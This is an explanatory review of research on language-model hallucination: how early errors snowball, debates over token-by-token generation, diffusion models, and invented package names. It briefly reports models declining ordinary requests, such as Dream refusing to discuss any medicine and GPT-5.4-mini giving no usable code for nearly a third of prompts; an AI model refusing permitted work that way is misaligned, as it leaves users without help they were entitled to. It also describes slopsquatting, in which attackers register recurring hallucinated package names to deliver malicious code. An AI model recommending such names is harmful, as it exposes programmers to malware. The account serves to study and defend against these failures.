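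The planted errors had almost no effect. In the second sentence, 91.5% of the facts were correct after a false opening, compared with 92.0% after the original one. Across all the text after the first sentence, accuracy was slightly higher in the biographies with the false opening, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues also looked at errors the model made by itself. After a wrong fact, the next fact was slightly more likely to be wrong too, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no measurable link to facts further on.

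Accuracy fell as the biographies got longer, from 94.5% at around 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call facts exhaustion. A short biography can include only what the model has learned best, but a longer one requires details it has learned less well. In support of this, accuracy dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved on to others.

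These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, but the false statements were of different kinds. If the model gets Harrison Ford's birth year wrong, the next sentence, about an early film role, will be the same as if the year were right. But after writing "No, 9677 is not prime", the model has to explain its answer, and every explanation that fits is false. On this reading, an early error snowballs when the text after it has to justify it, explain it or calculate with it. Recommending an invented command is clearly an error of that kind, because the user expects the model to explain how the command works.

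The experiment was also limited to one model, GPT-4o, which made few errors on these biographies, so there were few to spread. The planted error, an altered birthday, was also about as harmless as possible, and a false profession would have been a harder test.

### The claim that larger models are less reliable

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had 11 open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to mark each claim as supported or unsupported. The paper opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable", and Chakrabarti argues that errors snowball faster in larger models because of something that does not show up in the models' own probabilities.

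The argument starts by comparing a model with a stronger one, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. For each possible next token $x$, let $p_M(x)$ be the model's probability and $p_O(x)$ the oracle's. Their disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x).$$

If we average over the tokens the model might pick, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}} .$$

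Suppose a model gives "Use" and "There is no" a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then $\delta$ is 1.61 for "Use" and −0.59 for "There is no". The mean is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the variance is 1.21. Most of the disagreement is therefore risk, so how far the model departs from the oracle depends heavily on which token the software draws. Once it has drawn "Use", the word is in the context and the choice is no longer random.

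The split is a standard identity that holds for any quantity, so it is not evidence about hallucination by itself. It is useful because nobody can calculate the risk from the model's own probabilities. Entropy, which is calculated from those probabilities, jumps at the start of a fabrication and loses half of that jump in less than one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti describes the model in this stretch as confident but precarious.

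The difference is real but lasts only a few tokens. In the 8B model, the risk, measured as a standard deviation, was 0.75 before a fabrication and settled at 0.82 afterwards. Entropy rose by about the same proportion, from 0.57 to 0.63. In the smaller models, entropy stayed further above its earlier level than risk did. The brief extra risk may matter if it falls where the next claim begins, but it does little to explain a failure that is supposed to run through a whole answer.

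To measure snowballing from one claim to the next, Chakrabarti divides the chance that a claim is unsupported when the previous one was unsupported by the same chance when the previous one was supported. To avoid simply comparing familiar topics with obscure ones, the calculation uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim. The ratio rises with size:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
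|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

But both columns of percentages fall as the models get larger. Even after a fabrication, the largest model is much less likely than the smallest to fabricate again. The ratio climbs because the first column falls proportionally faster than the second, and from 1.7B upwards the difference between the columns stays at about 20 percentage points. The ratio also doesn't establish that one error causes the next. If a model puts its best-known facts first and obscure ones last, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, unsupported claims will cluster near the end of an answer even if they don't influence one another.

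The headline claim has the same problem. For each model, Chakrabarti estimates the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. On LongFact++, the largest of the three question sets, the relative rise was 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 152.8% for the largest. Multiplying out gives a different picture. (The products are approximate, because the two estimates come from different statistical fits.)

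| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Implied share at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The 32B model is less accurate at the end of its answers than at the start, but more accurate throughout than any smaller model. Its relative rise in errors is large mainly because it starts with so few. A model whose error rate went from 1% to 3% would have a relative rise of 200% and would rank as the least reliable by this measure.

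The pattern is less clear in the other two question sets. On biographies, the same calculation gives about 45% for the 32B model at the end and 36% for the 14B model, so the bigger model may finish worse there. On subjects taken from real chatbot conversations, the figures are 85% for the 32B model, 92% for the 0.6B model and 70% for the 14B model, the lowest of all. The largest model never does worse than the smallest at any point in either set. It is fair to conclude from the data that larger models lose more of their initial advantage as an answer goes on, but not that they are less reliable.

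Chakrabarti also tried to reduce the risk directly, with the oracle running alongside the model. Wherever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's probabilities for two tokens to halve the risk while keeping the average disagreement the same. Over the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35–74%, depending on the model. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Adjusting the probabilities in the opposite direction, to increase the risk, did not help in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, so it is unlikely that just any change to the probabilities would have worked as well.

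The reported figures are for the best of several settings, which Chakrabarti chose for each model after seeing the results. The figures for the Qwen3 and OLMo models are based on only about 20 answers each. The oracle's knowledge may also have leaked into the answers. Keeping the average fixed should prevent the oracle from supplying the answer directly, but its probabilities still determined which tokens lost weight. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling and not a usable method, since anyone with a stronger model could just ask it the question.

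In a second version of the test, Chakrabarti intervened only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21–60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence because the second claim in every selected pair was unsupported, so any change could only reduce the number of fabrications. In the 8B model, half of the claims that followed a fabrication were supported even without the intervention, and the intervention prevented 33–39% of the selected fabrications. Resampling the second claim without intervening might have prevented as many.

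Semantic entropy, a widely used hallucination detector, samples many answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, its scores were 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. Snel and Oh had found the same weakness on a smaller scale, within single hallucinated passages, which were typically only six to eight tokens long in their data.

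However, a low score here does not necessarily mean that the model was confident. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the original question and sorted those answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Suppose one answer invents "--sort=date" and then explains that "--sort=date-desc" reverses the order. Most of the other answers will not mention "date-desc", so they will all fall into the "neither" group and the score will be low. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the detector, but it comes as much from how the detector works as from the state of the model.

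### Errors across answers, turns and chained models

A chat model's context also contains its earlier answers, so an error could spread from one answer to the next. One blogger published a study plan and then tested this with an early version of GPT-3.5. The questions were easy, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each came after up to ten earlier questions with wrong answers, and the blogger varied the instructions to the model in ten ways.

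The first write-up, *Research Report*, described at most a small effect, such as a fall in accuracy from 100% to 86%. The blogger then found a bug, described in *i was wrong simulator theory is real*. The program had labelled the wrong answers as system messages, which normally contain the operator's instructions, instead of as messages from the assistant. With the right label, the effect was large. Under most of the instructions, one or two wrong answers made little difference, but after ten the model got about 70% of the new questions wrong. When instructed to be consistent with its earlier answers, the model was wrong more than 90% of the time after only four wrong answers.

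The bug served as a useful experiment, because the same false text influenced the model far more when the model's format marked it as the model's own output. Ten absurd answers in a row look like a game, and a person shown that transcript might also continue with "blue", so the result does not show that GPT-3.5 had lost information about the colour of apples.

Later studies used more realistic errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carried out a long series of simple steps, and the researchers controlled how many of the earlier steps in the context were wrong. The more errors the context contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long contexts better, but not the errors in them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that each step in that task combined a look-up with a two-digit addition. Models in its own tests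 had no such trouble with a written counter that only went up by one. It also notes that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found the effect in stronger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a wrong solution into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer, and asked the question again without hinting that the solution was wrong. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding, largely because the models repeated the error. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. Nam and colleagues note that many users already know the remedy of starting a new session. The tests were fairly small, with 43 mathematics problems and 50 coding problems,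 and the model had already failed each coding problem once.

Having an image to check its earlier statements against does not necessarily help a model. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 six-turn conversations about photographs. The third question presupposed something that was not in the photograph, the fourth referred to it as "it" or "they", and the fifth asked the model to reason from it. The sixth told the model to look closely at the image again.

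| Model | Correct, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 69% | 63% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% |

The recovery in the last turn is the most useful finding because it means that the models could still use the image but had been following the conversation instead. The earlier drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The questions differ from turn to turn, and the fifth is a harder trick question than the first, so accuracy might have dropped even if errors had not accumulated. The false premise also came from the user, so sycophancy may have contributed. But the accuracy of Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 hardly fell, so a false statement in the context does not necessarily cause a collapse.

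Errors can also pass between models. Companies increasingly chain several together: one extracts figures, a second analyses them, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain that wrote reports on company accounts by planting 346 wrong numbers after its first stage. In their example, the first model's output puts Boeing's cost of sales at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second model calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the fourth, which has no access to the accounts, approves the reasoning.

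When GPT-4o audited the text without access to the accounts, it flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first model's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Of all the errors, 23.7% reached the final report, where both GPT-4o and an automatic comparison with the source figures missed them. The invented explanation for Boeing's costs works like the invented description of "--sort=date", because it gives a reader a reason to believe the number. This can happen without any model building on its own earlier words, as long as each one uses the text it receives as if it were true.

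Singh and Pawar also compared two ways of checking the numbers. With an automatic check after every stage, 16.2% of the errors survived to the end. With a single check after the last stage, 58.4% survived, barely fewer than the 60.7% with no check. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than having them. But the final check could only flag errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections on to the next model, so the final check could not lower the survival rate. The fall in GPT-4o's detection rate is better evidence that errors are easier to catch early.

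## How far one-token-at-a-time generation is to blame

Some researchers blame hallucination on the generation loop itself, because it never deletes a token. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the best-known version of this argument under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) at Harvard.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree. If there is no way back in, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

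$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, the chance of a correct answer is 0.7%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance falls to one half at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. A better model only delays the decline, so LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, this time with the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

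The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda lists three: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Equal error rates are unrealistic because most tokens are nearly forced. If only ten of the 500 tokens are real decisions, and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer is right 90% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, write this as

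$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate of the rest, is close to zero.

But the jump from 0.7% to 90% comes from assuming fewer errors, not from concentrating them. At 1% per token, 500 tokens contain five errors on average. If those five all fell on the ten decisions, each decision would be wrong half the time and the answer would be right only 0.1% of the time. The result depends on how often the model gets its decisions right, which we can't learn from either formula.

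Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which 5–10% of tokens were key. At 9%, a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens, and with a 1% error rate at each, it is right 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens were key. But if the share of key tokens stays fixed, accuracy still falls exponentially with length. It avoids this only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, since even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together.

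The independence assumption fails too, though not always in the models' favour. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong but they come in runs of ten. A new run then starts about once in 1,000 tokens, and a 500-token answer avoids one about 61% of the time. Mekouar (2024), in *Investigating Hallucination Cascades in Autoregressive Large Language Models*, found such clustering in five small models, using other language models to label the tokens. Hallucinated tokens tended to follow one another, and the link weakened with distance. This fits snowballing, but it also means that more answers contain no errors than LeCun's formula predicts for the same share of wrong tokens. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that errors on long repetitive tasks accumulate faster than independence would predict.

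Whether an error is irreversible depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the grep reply reads "Use grep --sort=date. Actually, grep has no such option." If a correct answer may contain no false statement, the correction doesn't make this reply correct, but the same would be true of a person speaking aloud. If a correct answer only has to leave the user with the right information, the correction puts the reply back inside LeCun's smaller tree of correct answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that models that reason in writing can estimate a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

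Miranda suggests modelling recovery explicitly. If a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability $r$, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, it settles at 83% and doesn't keep falling as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes testing this against real systems but has no results yet.

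Reasoning models already provide some evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models had to look up a number for each word in a list and give the total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could handle only a few words. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning first, could handle over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. The extra tokens made a wrong total much less likely, whereas LeCun's formula with a fixed $e$ predicts that they would make it more likely.

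### Exposure bias

A related argument is that hallucination stems from a difference between training and use. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each token of a human text from the text's earlier words, a method called teacher forcing. When it answers a user, it continues from words it generated itself. It may therefore have had little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Researchers call the resulting weakness exposure bias.

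The best evidence that this causes hallucination comes from machine translation. For *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical texts, then tested them on medical and legal texts, IT manuals, film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Only 1–2% of the medical translations were hallucinations, compared with 33–35% of the others. One model translated a verse warning against those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

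Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further on their own output. For each sentence, the model produced four translations, and training made the ones closest to a human translation more probable. The hallucination rate on the unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another.

The original model gave the words of the right translation a clearly higher probability than those of a random medical sentence of the same length, but only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a translation that began wrongly faced almost no further penalty. This also explains why a wider search produced more hallucinations. Keeping 50 partial translations instead of one raised the original models' hallucination rates from 27–28% to 37–39%, because a hallucination that remained among the candidates after the first words could end up with the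 highest total probability.

The experiment supports a modest role for exposure bias. Most of the hallucinations remained after the extra training. The training also changed the goal from predicting each word to producing a good sentence, so some of the improvement may have come from the new goal rather than from practice on the model's own text.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found that continuing its own output had almost no effect on the quality of a model's writing. They compared how a model trained on Wikipedia continued real text and text it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, starting from real text should give a growing advantage. With openings of 20 to 60 words, the scores differed by less than 1% on five measures of quality and variety. Shuffling the words of the real opening did more damage, worsening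 one measure by 6–10%, but the model still went back to writing fairly normal sentences.

However, these measures compare wording with real text and do not check facts. In one sample, the model continued its own text about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam with a claim that someone flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. This continuation is fluent and could score well. The two studies do not really conflict, because a model can return to grammatical text after a bad opening and still get the facts wrong.

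Reinforcement learning also trains chat models on their own output, by scoring answers they generate. These models still fabricate, which suggests that exposure bias is not the main cause.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out when errors should grow with length. Training picks one model from a family of possible models. If some model in the family can reproduce the target texts' distribution exactly, ordinary next-token training has an error bound that does not depend on length. If none can, the squared distance between generated and real text can exceed that of the best model in the family by a factor proportional to length, and no method that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this in general. Real models surely fall into the second case, since none can represent everything people write.

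*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) had attributed the errors seen in practice more to factors such as architecture, data and optimisation than to any fundamental limit of next-token prediction. Both papers measure how well a model imitates its training text. But perfect imitation would not end fabrication, because even a calibrated model has to guess at facts that rarely appear in that text.

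### Faults of training and faults of generation

A next-token model that is always right could exist, because the chain rule can express any distribution over texts as a series of next-token probabilities, including a distribution that contains only true answers. This is the usual defence of token-by-token generation, but it doesn't show that training will find such a model.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that both sides of this debate overlook training. LeCun's formula assumes that the model predicts each next token well and describes how small errors add up. If that were the only problem, a program that checked the output and backtracked could fix it. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can fail to produce a good next-token predictor.

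Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route from the centre. The route is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because every point has only one predecessor. When working forwards, only the first step is difficult, since it determines which path the answer follows.

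During training, the model sees the correct earlier points of the route whenever it predicts a later one. It can find each later point by looking up what comes after the previous one, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, it no longer learns anything about planning from the later points, and the first point alone gives it too little guidance to learn the real solution.

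After training on 200,000 examples, the models fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five paths, they chose the right one about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, in most settings the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Training the models to write the route backwards greatly improved their accuracy, and even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. They still generated one token at a time, so that cannot have been the obstacle. Hiding the earlier points during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

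The grep answer has a similar structure. The model should begin with "Use" only if a suitable option exists, but it can predict the explanation that follows mostly from the command. Teacher forcing may therefore teach a model how to explain commands much better than when to recommend one. This is only an analogy, because the experiments used small models and an artificial puzzle, and a model can learn grep's options in many other ways from text about grep.

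A model that generates one token at a time can still prepare later ones. In their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, which it ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

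This counts against LeCun's claim that such models cannot plan their answers, but planning does not make an answer true. A model could also have planned the invented "sort=date" before it produces "Use". The opening word would then be more a sign of the fabrication than its cause. Nobody has traced whether this happens when a model invents a command.

### Whether forward-only generation makes hallucination unavoidable

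*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (Borrill, 2026) puts the most blame on the generation process, arguing that hallucination is a consequence of forward-only generation and "not a training artifact". According to Borrill, the process has no way to revise earlier tokens, no check against external truth, and no chance for the user or the world to reject a statement before it becomes part of the context. On this view, better training and written reasoning cannot solve the problem, because each new token is still permanent.

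Only the lack of revision is related to generating tokens in order. A model that produced its whole answer at once would still have no check against the world. Token-by-token generation also cannot explain why models differ so much. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both generate this way, but o4-mini gave far more false answers to the same questions.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, so the error may spread through the reasoning that follows. Researchers disagree about what happens after such an error. Krishnamurthy's review, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), suggests that early errors persist without growing, because a transformer's layers neither reduce a text's departure from the facts nor amplify it.

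*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how errors could grow instead. If every step has the same underlying failure rate $\bar q$, and earlier errors raise later failure rates by an amount that depends on a coefficient $c$, then the rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1} .$$

With $c = 0$ the rate stays constant, while with $c = 0.01$ it is 2.7 times as high by step 100. The paper does not estimate $c$ from data, and Krishnamurthy's review contains no new measurements. No single value of $c$ would probably fit every kind of error, since a wrong birthday barely affects the rest of a biography, while wrongly answering "No" when asked whether a number is prime leads straight to a false factor.

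### Diffusion language models

If left-to-right generation were the main cause, models that don't generate text in that order should fabricate less. A diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens and keeps those that best meet some criterion, such as high confidence, wherever they are in the text. It can therefore use later words when it fills in earlier ones.

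*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) pairs diffusion models with similar token-by-token models. The closest pair of base models is Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights. The researchers asked the models 5,000 short factual questions and had them describe 2,000 invented species and medicines. Each cell below gives the token-by-token model's result first and the diffusion model's second.

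| Pair | Wrong, of short questions answered | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LLaDA-8B (base) | 85.9%, 95.1% | 73.4%, 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B (base) | 89.1%, 92.5% | 94.1%, 98.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLaDA-8B (chat) | 81.2%, 94.8% | 96.3%, 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B (chat) | 86.9%, 93.1% | 79.6%, 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Fast-dLLM v2 (chat) | 86.9%, 91.2% | 79.6%, 78.6% |
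| Ling-mini-2.0, LLaDA2.0-mini (chat) | 90.6%, 89.9% | 80.2%, 39.3% |

The diffusion base models did worse on both tests. The chat models gave mixed results, and their successes with invented names may have little to do with diffusion. Dream often declined to discuss any medicine at all. LLaDA2.0-mini began 564 of its 1,215 refusals with "As of now, there is no", a stock opening that chat training could teach to either kind of model.

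Guo and Tan's tests of these models also do not show what happens when a model can revise its words, because in their setup a token stays in place once the model has filled it in. LLaDA mostly filled in its answers from left to right anyway. Dream followed that order less closely, and it improved when given more steps, while LLaDA did not.

Dream's failures show that a model can build on a stray token without working from left to right. Sometimes it first placed a number or a piece of code near the end of the answer, then filled in text leading up to it. One answer about the common name of a mushroom turned into a lesson on the area of a triangle. The researchers found such intrusions in 58% of the faulty Dream outputs they labelled. These errors arose because the model treated its early choices as fixed.

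*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it ran one model, Dimple, both ways. When Dimple described photographs by diffusion, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in them. When it generated descriptions in the style of a token-by-token model, the figure was 16.2%. But a different diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 11.7%. Diffusion does not necessarily increase fabrication, then, but there is no sign yet that it generally reduces it.

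### What starts a false claim and what sustains it

Errors have little chance to compound in a short answer. At LeCun's illustrative error rate of 1% per token, a three-token answer would be wrong only about 3% of the time, yet o4-mini was wrong on more than three quarters of the short factual questions it was given. The first false claim must usually come from something else, such as a fact the model never learned well, training that favours guessing, or a familiar name that switches off its tendency to decline. Generating tokens in order contributes when the model has to start answering before it has worked out the answer, but reasoning first can remove much of that problem, even though the model still generates one token at a time.

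The loop matters more for sustaining the claim, because it keeps the claim in the context, but it does not force the model to build on that claim. The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In the grep reply, training determines how likely the sentence after "--sort=date" is to explain the option or retract it.

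## Invented syntax, packages and references: why they look right and whether they recur

A model generates the explanation that follows "grep --sort=date" to fit the command, so their agreement is weak evidence that the option exists. A user can learn more by asking again in a new chat, where the first answer is no longer in the context. If the model now offers "--order-by=mtime", at least one of the answers is suspect. If it offers "--sort=date" again, the option may still not exist, because models can repeat a fabrication.

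### Guesses that follow a convention

How often a fabrication recurs depends on how many alternatives look equally plausible. If a model gives the possible answers probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two independent samples agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, each date has a probability of 1/365, so two sampled answers agree about 0.3% of the time. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, as expected. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, like those that appear only once in training text, and no pattern makes one wrong date much more likely than another.

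Command options follow patterns because programmers copy each other's conventions. Both ls and ripgrep have a "--sort" option, so a person who had never read grep's manual could sensibly, but wrongly, guess that grep has one too. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one such guess, two samples will agree at least 81% of the time. Guesses of this kind are often right, which is partly why models are useful for programming.

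Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, describes asking Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby. Claude invented three methods (named operations) in a row. Sloan would have guessed the same names, and thinks most Ruby programmers would have too, but wouldn't present such a guess as fact without a memory of learning the methods. Sloan argues that models lack this kind of memory and will go on hallucinating until a new kind of model "lives" in the world. The comparison is good, but the prediction goes too far, because models already have some internal signal of unfamiliarity and training can make them decline more often. Claude may have failed to decline in the Ruby case because the library was familiar, even though the methods were not.

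### Invented packages

The largest measurements of recurrence come from software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to use. Python programmers get them mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Programmers can download and install a package with a single command, such as "pip install" followed by the package's name.

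In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues counted how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models about 19,200 programming tasks each per language and collected 576,000 code samples. Two of the models worked only in Python. Some tasks were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and Llama 2 wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

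Package names can't be read reliably from code, because a program imports modules, and a module's name can differ from that of the package containing it. The researchers collected any install commands and also asked each model twice which packages it would need, once with its own code and once with the original task. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%), with 205,474 different names among them, did not exist in the registry for the task's language. The rate of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

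Spracklen and colleagues tested recurrence by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and running each one ten more times on four of the models. The same false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never came back in 39%, and fell in between in the other 18%. A name with a 90% chance of appearing on each run would appear in all ten only 35% of the time, so many of the recurring names must have been close to certain. The names that never returned were more like a model's guesses at an unfamiliar person's birthday, which change from run to run.

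The 43% probably overstates the share of all the names a model might invent that would recur on nearly every run, because such names are more likely to enter the sample. But it is the relevant figure for a user who has just received an invented name and wonders whether asking again would expose it.

Most of the names were not misspellings. Of the 76,489 different Python names, only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six changes away. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had since disappeared, and 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model recommended for Python, much as "--sort" is a real option of a different program. Spracklen and colleagues leave the cause of the rest open. Convention could explain many of them, because a name that joins two ordinary words in the usual way can look right even when its spelling is far from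 any real name.

If invented names recur because their tokens have high probability, favoring likely tokens should not remove them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared default settings with always choosing the most probable token in eight models, some of them very small. The share of named Python packages that were invented fell only from 24.7% to 19.3%. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier found slightly more invented packages when they excluded unlikely tokens from sampling.

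### When someone registers the name

An invented grep option only produces an error message, but an invented package name can start to work, because anyone may publish a package under an unclaimed name. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes which invented names recur, and publishes malicious code under one of them. A programmer who then gets that name from the model and runs the install command downloads the attacker's code.

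The attack is practical because invented names recur, since a name that appears once in a thousand answers would attract few victims. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account for practitioners, points out that looking up a name in the registry won't expose the attack, because the name will be there once the attacker has registered it. The attacker can also add convincing documentation.

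The most recent rates come from Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Churilov gave the same set of prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Invented, of packages mentioned | Answers with an invented package | Declined or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
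| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on the first measure and first on the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model here, is no worse than the others, whereas open models were far behind in 2024.

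Churilov concludes that the best models are still at the level of the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The rates also depend a good deal on what is counted as an invention. An earlier version of Churilov's paper counted some correct import lines as inventions because the module and package had different names. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the default rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

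All five models invented the same 104 package names, a small share of the 2,282 false names in the study. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names came from only one model. But a second chatbot from another company would not be an independent check on those 104. Just over half of them were one character away from a registered package, although near misses are easy to produce when PyPI alone has 857,000 names.

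Churilov suggests that models may share such errors because they learn from the same informal tutorials or because they extend the same conventions. The web framework Ember illustrates the second cause. Programmers who use Ember import a module called "@ember/service", which looks exactly like the name of an npm package, so models also recommend installing it. No such package exists, because Ember ships the module inside its main package. The invented command uses a real module name and follows a real convention that does not apply to this module.

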